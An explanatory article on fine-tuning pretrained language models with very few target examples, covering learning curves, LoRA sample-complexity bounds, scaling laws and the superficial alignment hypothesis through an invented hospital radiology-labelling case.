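# Fine-tuning a general pretrained model with very few target examples

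## A general model, a few target examples and a large mixed pool

A pretrained model is a neural network that has already learned from a large and varied body of data, usually text, images or both. Language models are the best-known kind. Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the next word of ordinary text well. The resulting model can do many tasks tolerably, but perhaps not the specific one its user needs. The standard remedy is fine-tuning, which continues the training from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset chosen for that task.

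Often, however, very few examples of the target task are available. A clinic may have only a few dozen reports that a doctor has marked up, but it can get almost any amount of general data, such as public collections of instructions and answers on many subjects. The problem is how much a model can learn from the few examples, and whether the general data can make up for the shortage.

In their survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, April 2026), Szep, Rueckert and colleagues warn especially of overfitting, where the model learns quirks of the few examples instead of the task, and catastrophic forgetting, where training on the new data destroys abilities the model had before. They conclude that larger models need fewer examples, that data quality matters more than quantity, and that most abilities come from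 pretraining, with fine-tuning mainly shaping behaviour. Much of their numerical advice, though, concerns datasets far larger than a few dozen examples. They put the point of diminishing returns at around 10,000 to 40,000 examples for the less compute-intensive kinds of fine-tuning, and consider full fine-tuning the better choice only at around a million.

### Loss, gradient steps, LoRA and embeddings

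A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. Language models use the log-loss. Let θ stand for all the model's weights, and let z be an example: an input together with its correct output, which is T tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, write the loss as

ℓ(θ, z) = −(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position t, given the input and the correct tokens before it. Suppose the correct output has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The loss is then about 0.86. If training raises the 0.2 to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.31, and it would reach zero only if the model were certain of both tokens.

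The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ, x), is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on example x rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ, x)

The learning rate η is a small positive number. In practice, each step averages over a batch of examples, and an optimiser such as Adam rescales it. If η is small enough, the step lowers the loss on x. It also raises or lowers the loss on every other example, because all examples share the same weights. Training on a general example can therefore help or harm a narrow task.

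LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces how many numbers fine-tuning has to train. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the number in W. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on choosing training data, used LoRA on the language model Llama-2-7B and trained less than 2 per cent as many numbers as the model contains. Adding BA to W after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

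An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text or an image, with similar items getting similar lists. Some models put images and words in the same space, so a photograph of a heron lies near the word "heron". With embeddings, searching a large collection for items that resemble a given one takes little compute. But items the model treats as similar may differ in ways that matter for the task. For example, "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" may well lie close together.

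### The formal problem

The target distribution, P, is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct outputs: the cases on which the adapted model will be judged. The aim is a low expected loss on new draws from P,

R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, z)], with z drawn from P.

Nobody can compute R, because nobody has all of P. The practitioner has n target examples, z₁ to zₙ, drawn independently from P, and a pool of N examples, x₁ to x_N, from other sources, which generally follow other distributions. A budget, b, sets the number of pool examples that may go into training. Jain and colleagues formulate the task as choosing a subset S of the pool, of size b, so that fine-tuning the pretrained model on S yields weights θ(S) with the lowest possible R(θ(S)). A separate test set, also drawn from P, provides an estimate of R.

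Some versions of the problem weight pool examples instead of including or excluding them. The target examples can join the training data, sit in a prompt or only guide the choice of S. Xia and colleagues worked with 9, 69 and 285 target examples and a pool of about 270,000, while Jain and colleagues had 1,024 and a pool of 36,864.

P covers the correct outputs as well as the inputs. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, trained models to find the phrases in radiology reports that rule something out. Under their rules, a report that an infarct "cannot be excluded" counts as a possible finding, but advice to get a further scan to exclude one "if indicated" does not count if the report describes no sign of an infarct. Another hospital could reasonably use different rules, and its target distribution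 would then differ even if its reports were identical. Part of what a few target examples convey is this kind of convention.

n should count every labelled target example that influenced any decision, but the number a paper reports is sometimes smaller. The smallest training sets of Weng and colleagues held 42 reports, but they used another 600 labelled reports to decide when to stop each training run. In *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize the same practice in image recognition, where many methods that supposedly learn from a few pictures per class rely on a large labelled set to tune their settings.

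One can measure how much the pool differs from the target. Liu and colleagues collected images relevant to five recognition tasks from a model's pretraining data, then trained a classifier to distinguish them from the tasks' own images. The classifier was right 90.2 per cent of the time on average, and 98.5 per cent on satellite photographs. If the two sources had been alike, it could have done no better than guess.

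### An invented example: the hospital with 40 reports

Suppose a hospital's radiologists dictate free-text reports on scans, and the hospital wants a language model to list the findings recorded as present in each report and leave out those recorded as absent. "Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" should yield only "pleural effusion". A radiologist has labelled 40 reports, so n = 40. The target distribution is the hospital's future reports, paired with the lists its radiologists would accept.

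The pool holds N = 270,000 general instruction examples, made up of sums with worked answers, summaries, trivia, letters and snippets of conversation, with no radiology reports. It is the same size as the pool that Xia and colleagues assembled from public collections. The budget is 13,500 examples, or 5 per cent of the pool, the same share that they selected.

The case is realistic. *PromptRad* (2026) describes a labeller for radiology reports that needs 32 labelled examples, with help from a standard medical vocabulary.

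Both of the obvious plans have problems. If the hospital trains on all the data together, its own reports make up one example in 6,751 and will have little effect on the model. If it trains on the 40 reports alone, and they are about as long as those of Weng and colleagues, which average 117 words, the training set contains only about 4,700 words. Checking the result is also difficult. If the hospital holds back ten reports as a test and the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is too large to tell a good method from a middling one.

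### Why target examples are scarce

Expert time, the usual explanation for small target sets, is only part of the reason. In the study by Weng and colleagues, a doctor needed three hours to label 100 radiology reports, so the full training set of 4,200 would take 63 to 126 hours, depending on how much practice speeds the work. Simpler labels take less time. In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) timed radiologists who filled in 14 fixed fields per report, and each report took about 40 seconds and cost about 42 euro cents. At these rates, the invented hospital's 40 reports would take between half an hour and an hour and a quarter to label. A hospital that cared about this one task could label several hundred more.

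The number of labelled examples still stays low for two reasons. Each new task or labelling convention starts with none, and some cases are rare no matter how long an expert spends labelling. Weng and colleagues built their collection of 6,000 reports by searching for twelve alarming terms, including "pulmonary TB", which occurs 15 times in the collection, compared with 2,180 times for "fracture".

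Machine labelling has also weakened the argument from cost. Weng and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.3 Chat, a commercial language model, could label their 4,200 training reports for about 76 US dollars, plus 6 to 12 hours of a specialist's time to write the instructions. Models trained on machine-made labels did somewhat worse than those trained on human labels, and the gap was widest for small training sets, so expert labels are still valuable when there are few of them.

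Legal examples cost more to produce, because the outputs are long and experts have to debate them. The legal benchmark *PLawBench* (2026) took an average of three expert hours per item. *CUAD* (2021), a collection of more than 500 contracts with some 13,000 expert annotations, took a year to build, and each law student received 70 to 100 hours of training before annotating. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024) estimates that repeating that work would cost about 2 million US dollars, though its stated assumptions (9,283 pages, four readings of each, 5 to 10 minutes per reading, 500 dollars an hour) give a range of 1.5 to 3.1 million.

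For many languages, hardly any text exists. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translations available for them. Nearly three-quarters (73.6 per cent) scored below 10, and more than half of those scored zero. *BYOL* (2026) sorts languages by the amount of text in a large web collection. For the lowest tier, with at most 5 million words, it describes building the language into a large model as not feasible at present and recommends machine translation instead. The label "low-resource" is a poor guide to what is available for a language, as Massoud and Ahmadi found it applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion.

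Someone has to physically show a robot each task. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people remotely controlling a two-handed robot recorded 38 demonstrations per person-hour. Together they recorded one about every 47 seconds, close to the 48 seconds that *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports for a different robot. At that rate, 50 demonstrations of a task take an hour or two of work, but they help little with other tasks. After fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of each of four pick-and-place tasks, one of the robots that Lee and colleagues tested succeeded in 47.3 per cent of attempts at those tasks and 3.1 per cent of attempts at seven others.

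### Neighbouring problems

Training from scratch on little data is a different problem because the small dataset must teach the model everything. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth year of the BabyLM challenge, which asks entrants to train a language model on under 100 million words, or under 10 million in the stricter track. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the 100 million words a child may have encountered by age 13 with the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3. The hospital's 4,700 words would be far too few to teach a model English, but they only need to redirect a model that already knows it.

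Coreset selection looks more like the present problem, since it also picks a small subset from a large dataset. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) describes the aim of coreset selection as finding a small, representative subset that preserves what accurate learning needs. *SubZeroCore* (2025) formally defines the goal as a subset on which a trained model generalises as well as one trained on the whole dataset. The test cases come from the same distribution as that dataset, so there is no separate target. This would be the wrong goal for the hospital, because a representative subset of its pool would keep the trivia and the letters in their original proportions. Matching the results of training on the whole pool is also the wrong standard, because Xia and colleagues often got better results from a well-chosen 5 per cent.

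In domain adaptation, the target differs from the source of the training data, but work in this area usually assumes that target inputs are plentiful and only their labels are missing. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines settings in which a model adapts to unlabelled target data, with or without access to labelled data from elsewhere. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) refers to "abundant unlabeled data" from the task. A real hospital would probably have years of unlabelled reports on its servers, but privacy rules prevent the project at the invented hospital from using its archive. Szep and colleagues report that continuing to pretrain on as few as 100,000 tokens of unlabelled text from the right field can help, and several hundred reports would supply that many. A hospital free to use its archive would therefore have good reason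 to try this before using a general pool.

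## How many target examples a task needs

Whether 40 labelled reports are enough for the hospital depends on the task's learning curve, a plot of performance on the target against the number of target examples in training. To draw one, a researcher fine-tunes the same pretrained model several times, each time on a larger random sample of target examples, and scores every model on the same test set. Let A(n) be the accuracy after training on n examples, so that A(0) is the accuracy before any fine-tuning, called the zero-shot baseline. A task is sample-efficient (many papers write data-efficient) if A(n) gets most of the way to its ceiling while n is small. A practitioner wants to know the smallest n at which A(n) reaches an acceptable level.

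The learning curve depends on the model and the training method as well as the task, so "this task needs 200 examples" is incomplete. Sample efficiency is separate from the size of the gain, since a model may need few examples for a tiny improvement or many for a huge one. Sample complexity is a related theoretical term for the number of examples that guarantees an expected loss within a chosen distance of the best achievable. That guarantee rests on stated assumptions and usually covers the worst case they allow, so the number can be far larger than a real task needs.

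### Thirty tasks on one model

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured learning curves for 30 tasks, including spotting drug side effects in medical case reports, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types, and solving logic puzzles. They trained all of the roughly eight billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model, on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 randomly chosen examples. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected string.

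Median accuracy across the 30 tasks was 49 per cent before fine-tuning, 67 per cent with 50 examples, 82 per cent with 500 and 94 per cent with 5,000. The first 50 examples raised the median by 18 points, the next 450 by 15, and the last 2,500 of the 5,000 by just over one point.

Individual tasks differ much more than these medians suggest. Two tasks from the same collection of reasoning tests have similar zero-shot scores. On one, which requires deductions about a timed sequence of events, the model went from 25 to 100 per cent, apparently with just the first 50 examples. On the other, which requires tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps, it went from 20 to 95 per cent, but most of the improvement came with the later examples. Je and Raffel describe several tasks like the second, where accuracy hardly changes with few examples and then climbs steeply after an inflection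 point.

A practitioner cannot tell from zero-shot accuracy which sort of task they have. Across the 30 tasks, its rank correlation with sample efficiency was −0.31 (1 means two orderings agree, −1 means one reverses the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated). One likely reason is that low scores can have different causes. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 26 per cent before fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing among the permitted answers. Exact matching gives no credit to a model that understands the question but words its answer differently. A few dozen examples can correct the wording but are much less likely to teach a skill the model lacks.

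### The area under the curve

To compare tasks, Je and Raffel rescale each curve so that it runs from 0 at the zero-shot baseline to 1 at the ceiling:

f(n) = (A(n) − A(0)) / (A_max − A(0))

A_max is the higher of human accuracy and the best accuracy they observed. When more data gave a worse model, they used the earlier, better score instead. They measured data efficiency as the area under f (AUC).

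The scale of the horizontal axis matters a great deal here. Their formal definition is a plain average of f over all counts from 0 to 5,000, but their experiments and their algorithm put the count on a base-2 logarithmic axis. The position of n on that axis is

x = log₂ n / log₂ 5,000

On a linear axis, a task that reached its ceiling at 50 examples would have an area above 0.99 and one that reached it at 500 would have about 0.95, so the two scores would barely differ. On the logarithmic axis, the areas are about 0.77 and 0.64.

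They approximate the curve from its area with a power function, f = x^p, where x is the rescaled example count (which they call n). The area under x^p between 0 and 1 is 1/(p + 1), so p = (1 − AUC)/AUC. The number of examples needed for 90 per cent of the possible gain is found by solving x^p = 0.9 for x and converting back with n = 5,000^x. If the AUC is 0.8, p is 0.25, x is 0.9⁴ or about 0.656, and n is about 270. If the AUC is 0.5, p is 1, x is 0.9 and n is about 2,100. On a linear axis, the same areas would give about 3,300 and 4,500 examples.

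The table applies the same calculation to four areas. The median of the 30 measured areas is about 0.41, and the lowest is 0.165, for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| AUC | p | Share of the gain from 40 examples | Examples for 70% of the gain | Examples for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 81% | 8 | 270 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 43% | 390 | 2,100 |
| 0.41 | 1.44 | 30% | 770 | 2,700 |
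| 0.165 | 5.06 | 1% | 2,800 | 4,200 |

If the hospital's task is typical, its 40 reports will bring about 30 per cent of the gain from 5,000. But they could bring most of it or almost none.

These numbers are rough, particularly at the top of the table. None of the 30 tasks has an area of 0.8, and the experiment could hardly have produced one. Je and Raffel measured nothing between 0 and 50 examples, so a curve that joins their measurements with straight lines and reaches its ceiling at 50 has an area of 0.770. That is the highest area they report, for the task on timed events. For this area, the power function puts 90 per cent of the gain at about 400 examples, although performance on the task had probably reached its ceiling by 50. The power functions that Je and Raffel drew from predicted areas missed the real curves by 8.5 per cent on average. The power function also gives no gain at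 one example, so it cannot represent the large gains from a single example reported in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

The rescaling also has drawbacks. BoolQ has the lowest area, but the model already answered 85 per cent of its questions correctly and the ceiling was 90, so the thousands of extra examples would add only five points. The ceiling may also be out of reach. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 25 to 65 per cent, while the human level is 90. Je and Raffel found that their estimates get worse on tasks like this one.

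### Predicting the curve from 32 labels

Measuring a curve up to 5,000 examples takes 5,000 labels, which is the labeling that the practitioner hoped to avoid. Je and Raffel therefore looked for a predictor that one could compute from a few labels before any fine-tuning, and the one they use compares gradients. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on two target examples, a small training step on the first changes the loss on the second by about −η g₁·g₂, where η is the learning rate. The cosine similarity of the gradients, g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖), is near 1 when a step on either example lowers the loss on both, near 0 when the step barely affects the other example, and negative when it raises the other example's loss. If the similarity is high for most pairs, training on a few examples should teach the model what it needs for the rest.

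The procedure starts with up to 2,500 unlabelled target inputs. The model answers all of them, and the practitioner keeps the 10% where the model gave its own answers the lowest probability. The practitioner then labels a random 32 of these, computes a gradient for each, and takes the median cosine similarity over all 496 pairs of gradients. A straight line fitted on tasks whose curves are already known converts this median into a predicted AUC. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the line is roughly AUC = 0.31 + 0.545 × median cosine similarity.

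Je and Raffel predicted each task's AUC from a line fitted on the other 29 tasks. The rank correlation between the median cosine and the measured AUC was 0.675, and the predicted AUC was off by 0.086 on average, which they report as an 8.6 per cent error. The same calculation gave an error of 0.124 with randomly drawn examples and 0.133 with the model's average confidence. They compare these errors with a rule that assumes no improvement before 5,000 examples, which has an error of 0.391 and is easy to beat. A fairer comparison is to guess the average AUC of the other 29 tasks for each task, which gives an error of about 0.13, calculated from their table of AUCs. The low-confidence cosine reduces that error by about a third, while random examples and average confidence reduce it by almost nothing.

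An error of 0.086 in the predicted AUC still leaves a wide range for the number of examples needed. If the predicted AUC is 0.5 and the true AUC is 0.086 higher or lower, reaching 70 per cent of the gain could take from about 170 to 750 examples.

The signal also changes during training. The median cosine, averaged over tasks, fell from 0.21 on the original model to 0.11 after fine-tuning on 50 examples and 0.095 after 500. This fits the idea that early examples teach what all the examples share, such as the answer format, and that the remaining mistakes are less related to one another.

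Je and Raffel compared three strategies for reaching 90 per cent of the ceiling. Labelling all 5,000 examples at the start wasted 2,602 labels on average. Labelling in stages and retraining after each stage wasted none, but took five extra training runs. Their predictor wasted 701 labels and took one extra run. Which strategy is cheapest depends on the price of a label. At the labelling speeds mentioned earlier, a radiologist would need between 8 and 21 hours to label 701 reports, so the hospital would probably do better to label in stages and stop when the curve flattens.

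The hospital would have trouble using the predictor anyway. It needs a large stock of unlabelled target inputs, which the hospital can't get under its privacy rules. When the 32 examples were drawn from the least confident 70 per cent of inputs instead of the least confident 10 per cent, the prediction was no longer statistically significant. The predictor also needs a line fitted on measured curves for the same model. The lines for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, two other open models, had different coefficients, and the correlations were weaker.

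### Why billions of weights do not call for billions of examples

Fifty examples are enough to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for some tasks, even though the model has eight billion weights. Fine-tuning starts with weights that are nearly all useful already, and it only has to find a change that is good enough. It therefore doesn't need as many examples as weights, the way solving for a set of unknowns needs as many equations as unknowns.

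Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how complicated that change has to be. They held the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of d numbers, v, which a fixed random projection P spread over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which this restricted training reaches 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, it was about 200 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same. Longer pretraining lowered the intrinsic dimension, and larger models generally had a lower one. The paper also derives a bound on the gap between training error and test error that depends on d and n and does not grow with the total number of weights.

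It is easy to read too much into the number 200. About two-thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" is right about that often, and 90 per cent of full performance is not hard to reach. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't directly imply that a task needs few examples. MRPC was among the slower tasks in Je and Raffel's experiments, with an AUC of 0.29, although they used a newer and much larger model.

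A more direct question is how the number of examples should grow with the size of the adapter, the small part of the model that fine-tuning trains. For LoRA, that size depends on the rank r and on the width d of the weight matrix. Arunan (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, proves that the excess risk, meaning the expected loss above the best achievable, is at most proportional to r·d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that in the worst case no method can do better than r·d/n. The proof assumes that some change of low rank is exactly right for the task and that the loss curves upwards like a bowl around it. (For ranks above the true one, the lower bound as stated conflicts with a later theorem in the same paper, by which a suitably regularised method pays only for the true rank. At the true rank they agree.)

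With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, r·d/n is 3.3 for 10,000 examples and about 820 for 40. Only the ratio between these values is meaningful, because the constants in the bounds are either unspecified or enormous. By that ratio, the hospital's error would be 250 times as large. But the lower bound has to cover every possible change of rank r as if all were equally plausible, which they are not after pretraining. A change that makes the model list findings in a given format is probably close to something it can already do, whereas most low-rank changes would turn its output into nonsense.

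Experiments on rank also suggest that the number of trainable weights does not limit learning in practice. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a study by the AI company Baseten, varied the rank from 8 to 128 with 5,000 training examples. Loss improved slightly up to about rank 64 and then levelled off, varying by at most about 0.01 over the whole range. In Arunan's theory, excess error grows in proportion to the rank once the rank is high enough. Arunan found that loss rose at high ranks in three sets of experiments on smaller models, and the rise was statistically significant in two. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves a milder dependence on rank for a LoRA variant with random factors, in which the gap between training and test error shrinks like √(r/n).

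### Caulkability

None of these bounds explains why a better-pretrained model should need fewer target examples. Many earlier theoretical results have the form

error ≤ m^(−a) + n^(−b)

where m is the amount of pretraining data, n the number of target examples, and a and b are constants. More pretraining shrinks the first term, but the exponent b stays the same, so target examples reduce the second term at the same rate however good the pretrained model is. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, set out conditions under which the exponent itself improves with m.

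They split the pretrained model into a feature extractor, which turns an input into internal features, and a head, which turns features into an answer. Both stay frozen. Between them goes a trainable adapter, which fills the gap as caulk fills the gap between a window and its frame. The ideal predictor f* is "caulkable" by the pretrained model if some adapter g from a given class makes

head(g(extractor(x)))

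match f*(x) to within a small error ε, on average over the target inputs. In their illustration, a model has learned to recognise beds in photographs and must now recognise them in clip art. If the clip-art features are a rotated and shifted copy of the photographic ones, the adapter only has to learn the rotation and the shift, which takes far fewer examples than learning what a bed looks like.

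The expected squared error is then at most of order

n^(−2αβ/(2αβ + 1))

up to logarithmic factors. Here α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the head responds to changes in its input, and β describes how simple the class of adapters is, with larger values for simpler classes. Suppose that α is 1. With β = 0.5, the exponent is −1/2, and cutting the error bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many target examples. With β = 2, the exponent is −4/5, and it takes about 18 times as many.

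If more pretraining makes a simpler adapter sufficient, β rises with m, and the number of target examples needed falls. Fukuchi and colleagues assume this effect but do not prove that any pretraining method has it, and they leave designing one that does as an open problem. They also assume bounded outputs and well-behaved noise. Their theorem covers regression and extends to yes-or-no classification at half the exponent. It applies to a single inserted adapter, so it does not yet cover LoRA, which changes many layers at once.

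The experiments offer only modest support for the theorem, because they vary model size and the theorem concerns the amount of pretraining data. An image model with 68 million weights did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter. Attaching image encoders of two sizes to a language model produced a similar pattern.

Other evidence that pretraining replaces target examples is more direct. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) tested a simple, non-pretrained text classifier on African-language news. It needed 400 to 800 labels per language to reach 90 to 95 per cent of its final score. In an earlier experiment, a large pretrained model reached about 93 per cent of full performance with ten examples per label. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes a way to express the value of pretraining as an amount of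 target data, called "effective data transferred". The measure comes from a 2021 study of models that learned to write Python code after pretraining on ordinary language. It is the extra Python data that a model of the same size, trained on Python alone, would have needed to match the pretrained model's loss.

### Fine-tuning scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from quantities such as model size and the number of examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted one for translation and summarisation with models of 1 to 16 billion weights:

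L = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, X is model size or the amount of pretraining data, E is a floor on the loss that more data cannot lower, and the other letters are fitted constants. To reach a given loss, D must be proportional to X^(−α/β). For LoRA, the exponent for model size was clearly larger than the exponent for examples, so under this law doubling the model's size more than halves the examples needed. Model size usually mattered more than pretraining data, and increasing the LoRA rank hardly mattered.

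This law is of little use for a handful of examples. The smallest dataset Zhang and colleagues used had 8,000 examples, more than the largest in Je and Raffel's main experiments. The formula also fails as D approaches zero, because the predicted loss grows without limit. A pretrained model given no examples has a finite loss, the zero-shot baseline.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a law for small image models that adds separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. They found that pretraining data mattered most and fine-tuning data least. Zhang and colleagues found a different order, and their law multiplies the terms. Multiplying makes the benefit of another target example depend on how much pretraining came before, which adding does not.

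Zhang and colleagues tested both forms on one translation task. When model size varied, the product predicted held-out results better, with an average error of 0.0048 against 0.0079 for the other form. When pretraining data varied, the errors were nearly equal (0.0068 and 0.0069). So for the quantity in the caulkability theorem, this comparison does not show whether pretraining changes how much each additional example helps.

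O'Neill and colleagues' work is more recent and closer to ordinary commercial practice, though it too starts at 5,000 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion weights with LoRA on two companies' tasks. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the validation loss by about 20 per cent on one task and 8 per cent on the other, with nearly the same percentages for all three model sizes. If each further tripling of the examples cut the loss by the same percentage, halving it would take about 30 times as many examples on the first task and several thousand times as many on the second. The task mattered much more than the model, as it did for Je and Raffel.

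A lower loss does not always mean better answers. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss and found that a straight line fit closely in only 39 per cent of cases. They did not study the number of fine-tuning examples, but their result is a reason for caution about predicting accuracy from loss.

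### What the count leaves out

The number of examples, n, doesn't account for their length, which can vary widely. Across the four datasets of O'Neill and colleagues, output tokens per example differed by a factor of about 20. The number of tokens explained around 60 per cent of the variation in final loss, while the model's loss before training explained 1 or 2 per cent. The hospital's target outputs are short lists of perhaps ten tokens each, so its 40 reports would supply only about 400 tokens to learn from, whereas 40 long legal opinions would supply many thousands.

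O'Neill and colleagues' data were unusually clean, because a model had revised every training answer until it passed the customer's own test. Their curves therefore describe learning without contradictory labels. If two of the hospital's radiologists disagreed about whether "cannot be excluded" counts as a finding, their labels would train the model toward opposite answers. With 40 reports, a few such conflicts could cancel much of what the model learns from the other labels.

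The number of examples also differs from the amount of training. Je and Raffel allowed up to 500 steps with 32 examples each, so a training set of 50 could be repeated up to 320 times, although they stopped early if the loss on some held-out examples stopped improving. (Those held-out examples, up to 10 for a training set of 50, are extra labelled examples not counted in n.) Researchers disagree about whether repetition can replace new data. O'Neill and colleagues found that 10,000 fresh examples beat two passes over 5,000 in every comparison, with a validation loss 16 per cent lower on average. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for long worked solutions to hard reasoning problems, where repeating fewer examples more often gave better benchmark scores for a fixed number of training updates.

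Much of this conflict may come from the choice of metric. In the Baseten runs, the validation loss rose after about two passes, yet the graded quality of the answers held steady or improved through eight, though the model became worse at following instructions in general. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) criticises earlier scaling laws for search models because they ignore repetition and assume that the model sees each example only once.

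Finally, it matters which examples the expert labels. When Je and Raffel repeated their experiment with different random samples, the typical task's accuracy shifted by two to three points with up to 500 examples and by about one point with 5,000. The choice of examples is a bigger concern for rare cases. If 2 per cent of the hospital's reports mention a collapsed lung, a random sample of 40 has a 45 per cent chance of containing none, and the hospital would need about 150 random reports to be 95 per cent sure of getting at least one.

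Active learning tries to get more improvement from each label by choosing which inputs to label. The simplest version runs the current model on unlabelled inputs, sends those with the least confident predictions to the expert, retrains and repeats. Choosing by uncertainty alone can select near-duplicates, or garbled inputs that nobody could label, so practitioners often also require the chosen examples to differ from one another. The low-confidence step in Je and Raffel's predictor borrows from active learning, and its 32 labelled examples could go straight into the training set. However, they drew all the training sets for their learning curves at random, so their results do not show whether 32 uncertain examples improve a model more than 32 ordinary ones.

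A project that chooses its training examples this way should still draw its test set at random. A test set chosen for uncertainty would contain too many hard cases, so the measured accuracy would be lower than the accuracy on the hospital's ordinary reports.

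## Bringing out an existing ability versus teaching a new one

One of Je and Raffel's reasoning tasks went from 25 to 100 per cent accuracy with about 50 examples. The usual explanation for a jump like that is that the pretrained model could already do the reasoning, and fine-tuning only made it do so by default. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining has already given the model the wanted behaviour, so the model produces it occasionally, or would with the right prompt.
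2. Some other behaviour is more likely by default. When a user asks a question, for instance, a model fresh from pretraining may reply with more questions.
3. A few examples are enough to distinguish the wanted behaviour from the alternatives.
4. Training on those examples makes the model prefer that behaviour on new inputs too.

Any of these can be false. A model that has read no Xhosa has no ability in it for fine-tuning to bring out. If none of the hospital's 40 reports mentions a collapsed lung, they can't be used to tell whether a model handles collapsed lungs properly. A model can also memorise the 40 reports without changing how it handles a new one.

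### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the claim comes from *LIMA* (2023). Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and got a good general assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (training the model to respond as users want) only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

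A thousand examples is a lot more than 40, and a general assistant is a broad target. The claim is also worded loosely enough that people disagree about what would refute it. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took it to mean that scores should level off after a few examples, and objected that on many tasks they keep rising. Chen and colleagues (2025) counted an ability as superficial if a model could gain it by retraining only its output layer, and found that mathematical reasoning did not meet this definition.

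Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the loose words with a length in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program can use the model without counting it toward the program's length, but its own code and any prompt, training examples or adapter weights it contains do count. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

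On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2 per cent. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight version's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with reference translations. In a control, the same methods brought a 7-billion-weight network with random weights to at most 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pretrained network, so the ability came from pretraining.

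The 4,358 bits measure program length, which is a different quantity from the number of examples. At the shortest lengths, the best programs were mostly compressed prompts. Fine-tuning on a subset of the data was best only at medium lengths, and LoRA adapters were best at the longest. The bit count also leaves out the search, so someone could try thousands of labelled examples and count only the best three.

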